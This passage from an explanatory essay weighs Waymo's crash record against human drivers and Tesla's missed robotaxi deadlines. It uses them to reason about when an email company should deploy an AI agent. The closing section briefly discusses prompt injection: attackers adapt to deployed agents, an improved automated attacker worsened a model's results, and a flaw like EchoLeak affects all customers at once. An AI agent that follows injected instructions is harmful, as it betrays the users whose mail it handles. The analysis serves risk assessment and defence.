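| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
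| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The last row depends partly on a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison using data up to the end of 2024. Companies have to report even trivial contacts to the government, but people often don't report real crashes, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided this was true of only 22% of the 736 incidents, including 64 with driverless Waymo cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than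 people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The review was not fully independent, because the researchers had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Only Waymo publishes the miles it drives without a driver, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company, and a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage.

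The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study, so the result doesn't cover freeway driving. It adds that the cars often drive empty, which makes the injury rate look better because fewer people are inside to get hurt. Waymo's current cities also get little snow.

On injury crashes, Waymo's cars have passed the 75% mark that Kalra and Groves counted as nearly perfect, at least on the streets where they drive. Waymo did this with fewer than 5,000 cars, and they have driven less than a ten-thousandth of the miles Americans drive in a year. Cars can therefore improve a great deal without the wide release that RAND's model relies on. But Waymo's cars practiced for several years on public roads with paying passengers, so their record supports starting small rather than keeping them off the road.

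Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars improved with use. In an earlier count on Waymo's site, they had 34 airbag crashes in their first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. They have had about 46 in the 200 million miles since, or 0.23 per million. The rate has roughly halved, which is too large a change to be chance. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from experience on the road, since Waymo also changed its software, cars and service areas.

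Driving more miles also doesn't guarantee that developers can fix the problems they find. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished updating its software in November 2025. A year later the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to investigate whether the fix had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. The fleet was growing, so the rate per mile may still have fallen, but the fix didn't solve the problem. Waymo had reported no collisions with the buses.

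### Tesla's dates

Someone who decides to wait for a self-driving car needs to know when it will arrive, and Tesla's forecasts have been unreliable. In 2016 Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Later he said that half the US population could be using robotaxis by the end of 2025. Tesla missed all three dates, and *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026) found in September that it was still far from the third goal.

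The newest promises differ in scope. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla moved its target for customers' cars to drive without supervision to the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside the small areas where its robotaxis operate. Six weeks later Musk was "99% confident" that the software would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The German report *Musk* (2026) adds that he would be "shocked" if it didn't.

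A buyer can ignore the 99% and use the record instead. A common rule of thumb for short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After three misses in three attempts, this gives the next promise a one-in-five chance of being met. If the email company's developer had this record, the company would put the chance of a better model at 20%. That is just below the 22% needed to justify waiting when an upgrade costs $200,000, so the company should deploy now.

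A city that decided in 2019 to wait for Tesla's robotaxis would also have passed over Waymo, which opened in Phoenix in 2020. As with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the better product came from a different developer.

### Roads don't fight back

The email company can't simply apply RAND's result to prompt injection, because attackers learn from deployment too. Once developers have taught a self-driving car to handle a situation, such as a construction zone, it usually doesn't become harder in response. But every AI agent in use gives attackers something to practise on, and a more widely used agent is more worth attacking. If attackers learn as fast as developers, early deployment won't reduce the attacks' success rate at all.

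Past results are also a better guide to future crashes than to future attacks. Waymo's next million miles on the same streets will probably be much like its last million, but Opus 5's coding results got much worse as soon as Gray Swan improved its automated attacker.

Failures are also more likely to happen at the same time in AI assistants than in self-driving cars. A flaw like EchoLeak can affect every customer at once. All of Waymo's cars may share the school bus fault, but it can cause a failure only when a car encounters a bus.

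RAND's estimate of the harm from waiting is so large partly because adoption is slow, and that doesn't apply to the email company either. If a country launches self-driving cars a year late, the cars also reach 80% of miles driven a year late, decades after the launch. The email company's agent can answer all the mail from its first day, so a six-month wait loses only six months of its work.
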